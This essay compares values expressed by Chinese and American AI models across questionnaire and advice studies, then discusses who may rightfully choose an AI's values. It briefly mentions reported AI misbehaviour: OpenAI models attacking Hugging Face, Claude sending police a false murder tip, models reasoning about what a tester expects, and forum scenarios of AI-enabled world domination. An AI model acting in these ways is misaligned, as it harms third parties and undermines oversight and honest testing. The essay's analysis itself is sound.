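Chinese state media reverse the usual contrast by portraying America as the society obsessed with money. A Global Times commentary calls the American approach to AI a "capital-driven race" that serves investors and rich countries, and presents China's freely available models as a public good. The criticism has some force, since expensive closed models exclude people who can't pay. But the writer also predicts that the winner of the AI race will be whoever creates "the broadest prosperity". Like Deng, the writer wants prosperity to reach everyone rather than a few.

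China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026) responds to a Guardian article that warned Britain against cheap Chinese AI. The columnist, Li Yang, lists recent failures of American systems, including an attack by OpenAI models on the AI company Hugging Face and a false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. He also points out that Western governments use AI for surveillance, and asks who can guarantee that for-profit companies "won't do evil".

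Li is right that a developer's nationality is poor evidence of its virtue. But his examples are mostly failures of security and control, so they don't show whether American companies chose better or worse values than Chinese ones. He also doesn't mention the rules that require Chinese services to avoid content the state forbids. His best point is that anyone can download many Chinese models, run them on their own computers and modify them, while users of a closed model depend on the company that runs it. Still, nobody can determine a downloaded model's values by inspecting the billions of numbers in its file, so people have to ask it questions and study the answers, as they do with a closed model.

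## Which values do today's AI systems express?

Chinese and American AI models give similar answers to moral questionnaires, and both answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. Neither group of models gives much weight to ambition or power. The two groups differ far more on questions about Chinese politics. All these results depend on how researchers ask the questions, and a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to the advice it would give the graduate.

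### Twenty models and two questionnaires

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* makes the most direct comparison. David Haslett and colleagues gave two questionnaires, which thousands of people had already answered, to ten models from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten from American companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about care, equality, rewarding people in proportion to their contribution, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers had ratings from 517 Chinese and 515 American people. The other consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers asked each question 20 times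 and averaged the results.

Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so the researchers standardised each set of answers to show only how high each rating was compared with the same respondent's other ratings. They then treated each set of 19 answers as an arrow in 19-dimensional space and measured the angle between a model's arrow and a person's. The cosine of the angle is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

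Suppose one person, rating how justifiable things are out of 10, gives divorce 9, the death penalty 5 and terrorism 1. Someone who rates them 6, 4 and 2 has a similarity of 1 with that person, because the order and relative spacing are the same. Someone who rates them 1, 5 and 9 has a similarity of −1 with the first person.

On the World Values Survey questions, the effect of a respondent's nationality was −0.30. This means that the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was, on average, 0.30 lower than their similarity to American respondents. The interaction between the respondent's nationality and the model's origin was 0.03, which is how much smaller the gap was for Chinese models than for American ones. The two figures together give the gap for each group:

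American models: 0.30 + 0.015 = 0.315

Chinese models: 0.30 − 0.015 = 0.285

Using a Chinese model therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap. The gap was this large even though the comparison with Chinese respondents used the models' answers in Chinese. The gap was smaller on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, at about 0.18, but there Chinese models matched Chinese respondents no better than American models did.

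The researchers also told the models that they were Chinese or American. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity rose by 0.038 when the assigned nationality matched the respondent's, and by 0.042 when the language matched. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the increases were 0.014 and 0.017. If the graduate writes in Chinese and mentions that she is from Chengdu, she might get answers slightly closer to those of Chinese respondents, but probably not close enough to reverse the overall pattern.

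Most of the identifiable difference came from a few topics. The models and the American respondents rated statements about care higher than any others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. The models and the Americans also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less justifiable, than Chinese respondents did.

None of the 19 survey questions concerns ambition or getting rich, so the study cannot show that Chinese models have an American view of economic success. Attitudes to authority did not produce the gap either, since the gap on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire would have been 0.028 wider without the authority statements. The "American values" in the study's title are therefore mostly about care, sex and punishment, and only partly about what the graduate and her parents disagree over.

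### Success and authority

Schwartz's theory of values covers success more directly. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 a questionnaire based on this theory. Each of the 40 items describes a person, such as a man who thinks it important to get ahead in life, and the respondent rates how similar they are to that person. All three models gave their highest ratings to items about helping others, equality and nature. They tended to rate achievement and power lower, and DeepSeek's ratings for these were the lowest of the three.

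DeepSeek's odds of rating one of these items higher were about an eighth of what the rest of the results would predict. But the sample was small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about one two-hundredth to nine-tenths, so the difference could be very large or slight.

Segerer links DeepSeek's low achievement ratings to China's collectivist culture, but this is doubtful because Schwartz's own surveys put China high on mastery, which includes ambition. A model that copied Chinese people would presumably rate achievement higher. DeepSeek's explanation of its ratings suggests a simpler cause: an AI has no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also denied wanting to impress people, but it chose "a little like me" because its users and developers judge its performance. Both answers concern what a chatbot is, so neither shows how the model would advise a person who wants to be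 rich.

Even so, researchers keep finding that AI models rate achievement low. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire to ten models, five American and five Chinese. The models rated self-direction, kindness and concern for everyone's welfare highest, and power, achievement and tradition lowest. Self-direction is close to autonomy, so this order would suit the graduate better than her parents. In *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier study in which models also gave less weight than people do to security, which her parents want for her.

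For *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether they agreed with statements from Kialo, a debating website, rather than asking the models about themselves. They scored the answers on scales devised by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who compared national cultures. Scores can range from −2 to +2. A positive score on one scale means accepting unequal power, and on another it means favouring achievement and wealth over quality of life. The table shows the results when each model answered in the main language of its home country.

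| Model | Language | Accepts unequal power | Favours achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | English | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3 | English | −0.52 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Chinese | −0.43 | −0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Chinese | −0.04 | 0.00 |

Surveys of people give China high scores on both scales. Negru and colleagues conclude that Qwen fits Chinese culture closely and that DeepSeek does not. They are right about DeepSeek, whose scores are close to Llama's. Its score for accepting unequal power was −0.22 in English, and it moved even further from the Chinese pattern when they asked in Chinese. Qwen's scores are about zero, so it fits only in the sense that it scored higher than the other three models. On unequal power, GPT-4.1 is much closer to Qwen than to Llama.

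The study's broader conclusion, that models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed, is weaker. It depends on a comparison limited to statements on which the American and Chinese groups had disagreed, so the groups were certain to differ. The four tested models also helped decide which values each statement measured, although human checkers confirmed about 95% of the relevance judgements they reviewed. Hofstede's achievement scale combines wealth with traditional gender roles, so a model's answers about women's pay can affect its score for success.

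One of the disagreements relates to the argument over lying flat. The American models agreed that developed countries should shorten the working year, and the Chinese models rejected the idea. With only two models in each group, though, the difference could come from the companies rather than the countries.

Chinese models do not clearly stand out even on the values that their own government promotes. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned news reports from the People's Daily into dilemmas about the twelve core socialist values, each with one option that upholds a value and one that goes against it. Models were scored on their average agreement with the options that uphold the values. In Chinese, Llama, an American model, scored within 2% of two Chinese Qwen models. Mistral, a French model, scored 29% below one of the Qwen models in Chinese, but almost the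 same as Llama in English.

The Qwen models supported freedom less strongly than Llama did, although freedom is one of the twelve values. However, it is easy to score high on this test because the option that conflicts with the value puts short-term or personal gain first. A model can choose honesty over a quick profit without having learned any distinctively Chinese values.

### Political answers

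Chinese models look much more distinctive when the questions are about China's government. In October 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published a study of 25 models from six countries. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes how the company asked them hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China, covering facts, opinions and what ought to happen. The models answered in their own words, and each received a score from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China).

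Chinese models took the six highest places, led by DeepSeek R1, while the lowest four were all American, with Grok 4.7 last. The Chinese model ranked higher in 106 of the 110 possible pairings between the ten Chinese and eleven American models. The exceptions involved two Chinese models, Ling 3.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro. MiMo ranked just below Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A model that ranks as highly pro-China can still criticize the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. The more pro-China models also mostly answer political questions rather than avoid them. DeepSeek's latest model often refused such questions, but most other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions.

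Ozerov states openly that the scale has a Western starting point. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, supports government authority, or describes the Chinese government favourably "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". These criteria measure different things, since a model could agree with an official claim because it is true, or support strong government everywhere without favouring China's. A Chinese researcher starting from Beijing's assumptions might use the same answers to measure how anti-China American models are. The order of the models would be much the same, but the point on the scale that counts as neutral could move.

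Language affected these answers more than it affected the moral ones. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Some models also gave more favourable answers when told they were working inside a company in mainland China.

A model's political answers may therefore not predict its moral ones. A model might repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan and still tell the graduate to take the job at the studio. This combination is unsurprising, because China's content rules address separatism in detail but barely cover careers or parents. The scale covers government authority, which is relevant to obedience to the state but not to obedience to a mother.

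### The limits of questionnaires

Refusals are a problem for anyone who gives a model a questionnaire. Five of Haslett's 20 models, including GPT-4o and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, refused some of the World Values Survey questions on all 20 attempts, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. The 0.30 gap is therefore based on the other 15 models. The refusals weren't random, because they included questions on which Chinese and American people tend to disagree, such as whether abortion is justifiable.

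Wording is a less visible problem. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map to 12 models. The researchers repeated each question with the same wording, then changed the instructions in 30 ways, some neutral, some friendly and some combative. For each model and question they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

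Suppose a model's ratings of how important God is vary by 0.5 points when researchers repeat the question and by 0.7 when they change the wording, for a total of 1.2 points of noise. If different models' average answers vary by 1 point, the noise is 1.2 times as large as the differences between models, so a single test cannot reliably distinguish this model from the average one.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 usable combinations of model and question. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, so a well-known commercial model was not necessarily more reliable. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

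The general pattern is still informative. All ten models that the researchers could place on the map, including four Chinese ones, fell in the half that favours self-expression over survival. A high ratio means only that models are hard to tell apart, as they would be if they all had similar values. The studies are therefore better evidence that models lean towards Western answers than that a particular model matches a particular country.

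The questions may also be too few to represent a culture. A model that shares Swedish views on divorce might not share Swedish views on hard work. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether researchers can reliably prompt models to adopt a particular culture's perspective. They found serious limitations in the survey methods that rely on these assumptions.

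Requiring a yes or no instead of a free answer also sometimes changed Ozerov's results substantially, and the models' written reasoning more often discussed which answer the tester expected. The graduate asking for advice isn't testing the model, so these results may not show how it would answer her.

It is also unclear what a model's answers mean. A model that says pleasing its parents matters to it can't be describing its own life, as a person would be, because it has no parents. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests given to models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that a word such as "values" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. They use the word to mean regular patterns in what a model writes, without assuming that the model cares about anything. With this definition, researchers can test whether a pattern in a model's questionnaire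 answers also appears in its advice.

AI models' questionnaire answers about values often don't match their choices. Huang and colleagues compared models' questionnaire ratings with the options that the same models chose in realistic situations. The correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. It was only slightly higher, at 0.41, for the 47 American volunteers whose answers they analysed, so people also show a gap between stated values and choices.

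### Advice about work and family

Huang's situations came from 3,000 Reddit posts by people seeking advice about careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. The researchers had GPT-4o and Qwen write possible actions that expressed different values, then asked ten models to choose among them, four at a time. The American and Chinese models chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair. Individual volunteers differed widely, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98.

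If models do behave like this, the graduate could consult five assistants and get the same opinion from each, while her parents, cousin and friends would give her more varied advice. But two models wrote all the options, and some may have been bad advice, which could explain the agreement. An action meant to express power, for example, might sound rude or reckless to almost anyone. The volunteers' average choices correlated with the models' at 0.99, which fits this explanation. The posts and the volunteers' answers don't show what people in China would choose.

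Jeripity Venkata's study of personal dilemmas found that the advice strongly favoured autonomy. One dilemma involved an eldest child who had a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents who needed support. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, the advice averaged 2.77 for emphasis on family and 3.15 for deference to authority.

The models were more cautious about challenging bosses than parents. When a user was certain that a manager had made a harmful decision, all three models tended to recommend caution and deference rather than speaking up. Jeripity Venkata suggests they learned this from human-resources guides and management forums. An assistant could therefore encourage the graduate to join the studio even if it disappoints her parents, then advise her not to contradict its director.

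Other research suggests that the models are not simply individualist. In a study of moral dilemmas that Liu and colleagues summarise, models put the community before the individual in 72% of cases. A model may favour the community on questions about recycling or paying taxes, but the person asking on questions about marriage or work.

Jeripity Venkata also tested whether advice changed with language when the user's stated country stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice was slightly more collectivist in the user's own language than in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was slightly more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice showed no clear change. Both shifts were about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, so writing in Chinese might slightly change the advice the graduate receives, in a direction that depends on the model.

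The study's comparison of this advice with people's actual values is less reliable. It treats question 45 of the World Values Survey as a question about divorce, but in Haslett's study of the same survey wave, divorce is question 185. This numbering affects the reported gaps between the advice and each country's values, but not the scores for the advice itself. All three models were American, so the study provides no evidence about Chinese models.

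Asking a model in English to imitate a Chinese speaker is no substitute for asking it in Chinese. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested eight models with 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family. The models either answered a translated question in the new language or were told to answer in English as a native speaker of that language.

When imitating a Korean speaker in English, the model used warmer words than it did in Korean, but it gave less concrete advice, paid less attention to the other person's feelings and recommended confrontation more often. In one case, a woman complained that her boyfriend answered every criticism by saying he hadn't meant any harm. In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that she wanted to improve the relationship. In English as a Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. Won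 and Hu did not compare either kind of advice with what Koreans would say, so a difference between languages does not prove that a model has learned a culture's values.

Language can also change how a model rates the options. In an example from *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 10 out of 10 in Chinese but 7 out of 10 in English. Newer models may be more consistent. But a student who received the Chinese answer could reasonably have taken the rating as a fact about the university, when it depended on her language.

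### Does a model's country predict its values?

A model's country of origin predicts its answers about Chinese politics well, but its broader moral values poorly. The evidence on success and authority is more limited, but models from the same country seem to differ on these at least as much as models from different countries do. For example, DeepSeek is closer to Llama than to Qwen on both Hofstede scales in the table.

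Even models from one company can differ greatly. Nguyen and Ahmad placed three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on the cultural map. The two smaller ones scored 3.8 and 4.0 on the secular-rational axis, well above most of the other models, while the largest scored −0.6, on the traditional side. Country and developer can't explain this difference of more than four units, since all three models share both. Some of it may be noise, because small models can answer erratically.

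Larger commercial models are more alike in the values they express. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with people on Schwartz's values and found that models from different countries clustered at the edge of the human range and varied less than the population of any country in the study. The larger commercial models were closest to optimistic, open-minded people. A model from a French or Chinese developer seems more likely to fall within this cluster than outside it.

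The dominance of English text may be part of the reason. Haslett and colleagues add that some developers train models on the output of other companies' models, which could pass on values along with skills. They note that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this. Developers in both countries also train models to be harmless, and Americans rate avoiding harm more highly than Chinese respondents do. The researchers call these explanations speculative because companies keep most of their training data secret.

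The graduate could reasonably use the country where a model was developed to predict its opinion of the Communist Party, but this would help her much less in predicting whether it would recommend the civil service. Huang's study is the best evidence that Chinese and American models give similar career advice, but it used posts from an American website, and probably few of the people who wrote them had parents who wanted them to take a government job in Sichuan.

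## Who has the right to choose the values of an AI system that others use?

Nobody has a right to choose an AI system's values for everyone who uses it. The graduate has the strongest claim over the advice she gets about her own life. Developers may decide what to offer, as long as people can really refuse it, and governments may set limits to protect others. But being successful or popular does not by itself give a government the right to choose the system's values for everyone.

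### Accepted, good and rightful

Max Weber called a government legitimate if its subjects believed in its authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought this belief could come from tradition, a leader's charisma or trust in the law, and he left aside whether the belief was correct. Legitimacy in this sense means acceptance, which is different from deciding well or having the right to decide.

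Suppose a company supplies a hospital with an AI assistant that reports test results. Without asking the hospital, the company sets the assistant to tell cancer patients' families before the patients. Patients come to approve because the assistant keeps telling them that this is kinder, though some lose months in which they could have had treatment. Despite their approval, the rule is a bad one and the company had no right to choose it.

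A technician then secretly changes the setting so that the assistant asks each patient in advance whom to tell. This rule is better, but he had no right to introduce it, and most patients would be angry if they found out. Finally, the hospital's board, which patients elect to make such decisions, votes to text every result to the patient's family. The board had the right to decide, but it chose a bad rule that patients hate.

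*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons, 1999) distinguishes a justified state from a legitimate one. A state is justified if it is morally acceptable and better than having no state, and legitimate if it has a right to impose duties on particular people and enforce them. Simmons compares this with a business, which can be efficient, generous and useful to its customers without having any right to make anyone become a customer.

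Like the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, Simmons holds that a state's right to rule comes from people's actual consent, which must be free and informed. A state can therefore be legitimate for some of its subjects and not for others. He rejects Weber's use of the word "legitimate" because it would allow a state to make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people.

David Hume had already objected to Locke that most states began in violence and never asked for consent, so requiring consent would condemn nearly all of them. Kant argued instead that nobody's rights are secure without common laws, so everyone has a duty to live under them, whether or not they agreed to. Simmons doubts that this duty would bind a person to one particular state.

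Kant's argument about states would not help a developer much, even if it is right. People need courts and police to protect their rights, but they don't need a chatbot for that. A company that wants to choose values for its users needs something closer to their consent.

### The developer

A developer can argue that it has the right to choose the system's values because it built the system and pays to run it. A newspaper's owner may choose its editorial line, and readers who dislike it can buy another paper. Similarly, users accept a developer's terms before they start and can leave whenever they like.

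But few people read the terms, which wouldn't tell the graduate how much weight the assistant gives her parents' wishes anyway. Leaving may not help her if other models give nearly the same advice, as Huang's study suggests. Her mother, whose life the advice also affects, never agreed to anything. Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

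The developer can reply that consent needn't cover every detail, since patients consent to operations they don't fully understand, and that people can stop using an app without coming to harm. This is a good reply to the graduate, who can ask her cousin instead, but a poor one to a job applicant if the employer uses the model to reject candidates, or to a pensioner if the tax office will answer her only through a chatbot.

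A developer's right to choose a system's values therefore weakens as the system becomes harder for people to refuse. Owning the system doesn't restore that right, just as owning a flat doesn't entitle a landlord to choose his tenant's religion, even if she has nowhere else to live.

### The state and the case for meritocracy

A state can argue that somebody has to stop companies from harming people, and that only a government can enforce the same rules on every company. It can also argue that a foreign company has no better claim than the Chinese government to decide what is acceptable in China.

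Sovereignty gives other countries a reason not to interfere, but it doesn't show what a government may do to its own citizens. The law doesn't show this either if the same government wrote it. Elected governments can reply that voters can remove them. The Chinese government's defenders more often point to its results.

*Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020), a study of Chinese public opinion, reports that China's income per person had risen about 60-fold since market reforms began in 1978, and that growth had helped to lift more than 800 million people out of poverty. Political scientists call the support a government gains from such results "performance legitimacy". Some defenders of the Chinese government go further and say that it has earned the right to rule.

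Simmons's point about useful businesses counts against the idea that good results create a right to rule. A surgeon who saves your life doesn't gain the right to choose your career. If good results did create such a right, a long recession would presumably remove it. Raising incomes is also evidence of economic judgement, but not of knowing how much a daughter owes her parents.

The political theorist Daniel Bell gave a fuller defence in *The China Model* (2015). He calls his ideal political meritocracy, meaning rule by people selected for unusual ability and virtue. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is Chinese Meritocracy the New Black?*, candidates must show intellectual ability, social skills and virtue. They pass examinations and then prove themselves in lower levels of government. Bell would keep elections at the local level, test new policies at the middle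 level and reserve meritocracy for the top.

Bell argues that governing a huge country takes knowledge that most voters lack, and that elected leaders neglect people who can't vote for them, such as foreigners and future generations. The second point matters for AI because American politicians regulate companies whose models advise people in other countries, though a Chinese official's promotion doesn't depend on those people either.

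Bai (2016), reviewing Bell's *The China Model* under the same title, explains that Bell's system requires one-party rule because training leaders takes so long that candidates need a guarantee they will eventually use their training. Bai adds that Bell would then hold a referendum to settle whether the system is legitimate. By proposing this, Bell concedes that ability alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. China has never held such a referendum.

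Critics also doubt that China works as Bell describes. ChinaFile's *A New Book Praises China's Governance Model, But Overlooks Its Politics* cites the 2015 explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, which killed 173 people and which many blamed on corrupt ties between business and officials. Cunningham and colleagues write that Xi Jinping's centralisation of power and demands for ideological conformity have undermined reforms meant to promote officials on merit.

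Bell can answer that he is describing an ideal for judging the real system. That defends the ideal but gives today's officials no authority unless they meet it. Even the best of them would have trouble with the graduate's question. An examination can show that an official understands youth unemployment, but not that he knows how somebody else's daughter should rank obedience and autonomy.

### Do Chinese citizens support their government?

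*Understanding CCP Resilience* reports the best-known surveys of support for the Chinese government, conducted by a research group at Harvard's Ash Center. In eight rounds between 2003 and 2016, interviewers spoke face to face with more than 31,000 people. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86.1% to 93.1%, and satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level of government, rose from 43.6% to 70.2%.

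Satisfaction increased most among poorer people and those living inland. It was also higher where local governments spent more of their budgets on education, health and welfare. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that people were responding mainly to real changes in their lives. The low early scores for townships support this conclusion, since people who gave only safe answers would have praised every level of government. But someone might feel free to criticise a local official and still be afraid to criticise Beijing.

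Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), tested for this fear with list experiments. The researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. People say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal an opinion about the sensitive one. Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements equally often, and the sensitive statement should account for any difference:

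share who agree = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

Suppose people who see three statements agree with 1.4 of them on average, and people who also see "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership" agree with 2.1. The difference is 0.7, so about 70% support him. The method hides individual answers unless someone agrees with all the statements or none, so the researchers chose three harmless statements that few people would accept or reject as a set.

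They ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020. Quotas matched the samples to the census by age, sex, income and province. They put the same statements to respondents directly and in lists.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly (%) | Estimate from lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95 | 65–70 |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90–94 | about 65 |
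| China's system of government is better than any other I can think of | 85–89 | just over 50 |

The results on protest differed even more. When the researchers asked directly in June, 64% said they would not protest against the government, and only 8% of those (about 5% of all respondents) gave fear as the reason. In the list experiments, the figure was nearly 40% of all respondents.

Carter and colleagues treat their estimates of support as upper limits because people may worry that the government is monitoring an online survey, however the questions are arranged. They note that support was lowest on the question that referred least to the leadership. But that could also be because people like Xi more than the system he runs.

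List experiments can also underestimate support. A respondent who rushes and answers "two" whichever list he sees adds nothing to the difference between the groups, even if he sincerely supports the government. The researchers excluded the fastest and slowest respondents, and got similar results when they also excluded those who seemed inattentive.

Estimates from other list experiments vary widely. Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares five studies, whose figures for trust in or support for the national government or its leaders mostly fall between 62% and 77%. Hickel gets the highest figure, about 90%, by applying the small gap found in a 2013 survey to answers from 2018.

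Fear may not explain all of the gap. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese people did not give more politically correct answers when told that the Communist Party was connected to the survey. China Leadership Monitor suggests that some respondents may treat a survey as a test with right answers, like the exams on Party ideology they took at school.

More than half the public therefore probably supported the Chinese government in 2020, but far fewer than direct questions suggest. The graduate is somewhat more likely to be a supporter because, in many of the list experiments, support was 10 to 20 points higher among people with degrees than among those who had left after early middle school. Opinion may also have changed since 2020. *China from the Ground Up* (Liu and Guang) reports that the handling of Covid seems to have seriously damaged the Party's legitimacy,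 though the respondents were also very sceptical of the American system.

This is substantial acceptance, which is what interested Weber. It isn't consent in Simmons's sense, because someone who can't safely refuse hasn't given permission by agreeing. The surveys also asked about the government in general. A woman could approve of the Party because it built a clinic in her village and still not want it to choose the values of the assistant that advises her daughter.

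### The cultural community

A community can claim that its right to self-determination covers its moral traditions as well as its borders, because its members' choices make sense only within a shared language and way of life. If a foreign assistant taught millions of young people in Sichuan to describe their parents' wishes as pressure to be managed, it could change family life there without anyone having voted for the change or even discussed it.

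It is hard to decide who speaks for the community. Xunzi and the *Classic of Filial Piety* give different advice to a son whose father is wrong. The graduate also belongs to the community as much as her father does. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin warned in the 1990s that when outsiders grant rights to a culture, they often give its older men more power at the expense of its women.

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka distinguishes between protecting a group from outsiders and restricting the group's own members, and he generally supports only the first. Applied to AI, this would let a community insist that an assistant know its moral tradition and explain it fairly in the community's own language, but not that the assistant refuse to help a daughter who wants to leave home.

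This seems right, though it won't satisfy people who want their tradition protected only so that their children will stay in it. Kymlicka favours protection because a culture gives people meaningful options, so he already assumes that autonomy is valuable.

### The individual user

The graduate argues that she should decide what counts in choosing a job because she will spend the next 40 years in it. If a friend may not set her priorities without her permission, it's hard to see why a company or a ministry may do so through her phone.

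Her father could object that letting each user choose an assistant's values isn't neutral, because it puts autonomy first, which is what he disputes. She could reply that she remains free to obey him. She could tell the assistant to give her parents' wishes great weight, but she could not choose autonomy if he controlled the settings.

The reply is good but incomplete. Her father thinks she should obey whether or not she chooses to value obedience, and no setting under her control can give him that. Still, she is an adult, and he would need a strong argument for controlling what she may ask in private. Being her father gives him a reason to be heard, but it doesn't obviously give him the right to decide.

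Her right also covers only her own life. It doesn't let her set the values of her mother's assistant, or of one that a school uses to teach other people's children. And if her assistant helped her deceive her parents about money they had lent her, they could complain about how it treated them.

### American companies and their foreign users

Suppose a nurse in Nairobi asks an American company's assistant whether to keep sending a third of her salary to her parents. She uses the assistant every day, but this shows only that she finds it useful. She may never have noticed that it leans towards autonomy. Whether its advice is good for her depends partly on how much her parents need the money.

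One argument for the company's right to choose the assistant's values is that she accepted the terms and can stop using it. But she has no vote in the company or in elections to the United States Congress, which could regulate it. Kenya's parliament could pass its own rules, though a company might leave a small market rather than follow them. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies. In 2012 it held a vote on ending that arrangement, fewer than one in a thousand users took part, and the company ended it.

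A developer's case for choosing the values itself closely resembles Bell's. In both, a small group of able people writes the rules, and the public judges them by results but doesn't elect them. The same objection applies, because being good at building language models doesn't prove that someone is good at ranking values.

The main difference is that an American company can't imprison the nurse for disagreeing, and she can leave. The company therefore needs much less justification for choosing its model's values than a state does. It loses this advantage if her bank uses the model to decide who gets a loan, because she would then be subject to rules she didn't agree to and can't easily escape. American voters at least have some influence over the government that could change those rules.

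### Would a Chinese-led or an American-led AI be worse?

People in online forums about AI risk have argued about a larger version of this problem, in which one country develops AI far more capable than any human and uses it to dominate the world. One participant, a citizen of neither China nor the United States, asked why so many people assume that American control would be better.

The strongest case against Chinese control is that the best futures need moral progress, which requires people who are free to criticise what everyone else believes. Earlier generations were wrong about slavery and the status of women, so ours is probably wrong about something too. If a few leaders held power permanently, it might be impossible to correct their mistakes. This argument doesn't depend on the Party's current abuses, and a participant who made it even expected that ordinary people might live fairly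 well in a future led by the Party. The same participant pointed to Taiwan, which shares much of China's cultural heritage but is a liberal democracy, as evidence that the problem lies in the Party's system of government rather than in Chinese values.

The strongest reply is that American-led AI might not be democratic either. A company or president that controlled such a system would have an enormous advantage over everyone else in the country, including the courts and voters meant to restrain it. Another participant added that Americans tend to see their values as universal, and so might be more likely to impose them on the rest of the world.

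Some participants thought a communist party would share the wealth more widely. Others doubted that any government would keep looking after people who couldn't vote it out and whose work it no longer needed.

The argument about moral progress is a good reason to prefer a country where people can openly oppose their rulers, but it no longer supports American control once American institutions have lost their power to restrain whoever runs the AI. The participants were also mostly comparing how good or bad the results would be. Even if American control would be better for the nurse in Nairobi, that would not by itself give Americans a right to govern her.

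### Wants shaped by poverty or censorship

Consent and popularity count for less if people want something only because they have never had a better option. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's mind changes without his noticing, to spare him disappointment. Elster contrasted this with deliberately learning to want what one can have, by trying to see more good in it rather than by running down what one can't have.

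Luo Huazhong may defend lying flat only because he had no chance of promotion or home ownership, like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Or he may have tried a quiet life and found that he likes it, which is a good reason to keep living that way. Knowing whether he would change his mind if someone offered him a well-paid job would help us tell which.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a southern Indian village with no reliable supply of clean water. They had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme taught them about both, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum concluded that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they have what they need. She proposed judging this by a list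 of things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and well nourished.

Elster looks mainly at how people came to want something, whereas Nussbaum also looks at what they want. Her approach works even if we know nothing about a person's past, but it relies on a list of human needs, and whoever writes it might mistake their own culture's habits for needs.

Censorship can similarly limit what people want by hiding the alternatives. Economists gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, but access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive news. When the researchers also encouraged students to read foreign news for a while, many kept reading it afterwards, and their political views changed. Their earlier lack of interest was therefore poor evidence that they would have approved of the censorship if they had known what it hid.

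This doesn't entitle anyone to ignore what Chinese people say they want. An American developer might assume that a daughter who obeys her parents must be a victim of her upbringing. By the same reasoning, a Chinese official could dismiss an American's wish to earn more as a result of advertising and fear of medical bills. A want deserves less weight if there is specific evidence that the person lacked options or information, especially if people in her position change their minds once they have them, but not merely because it surprises an outsider.

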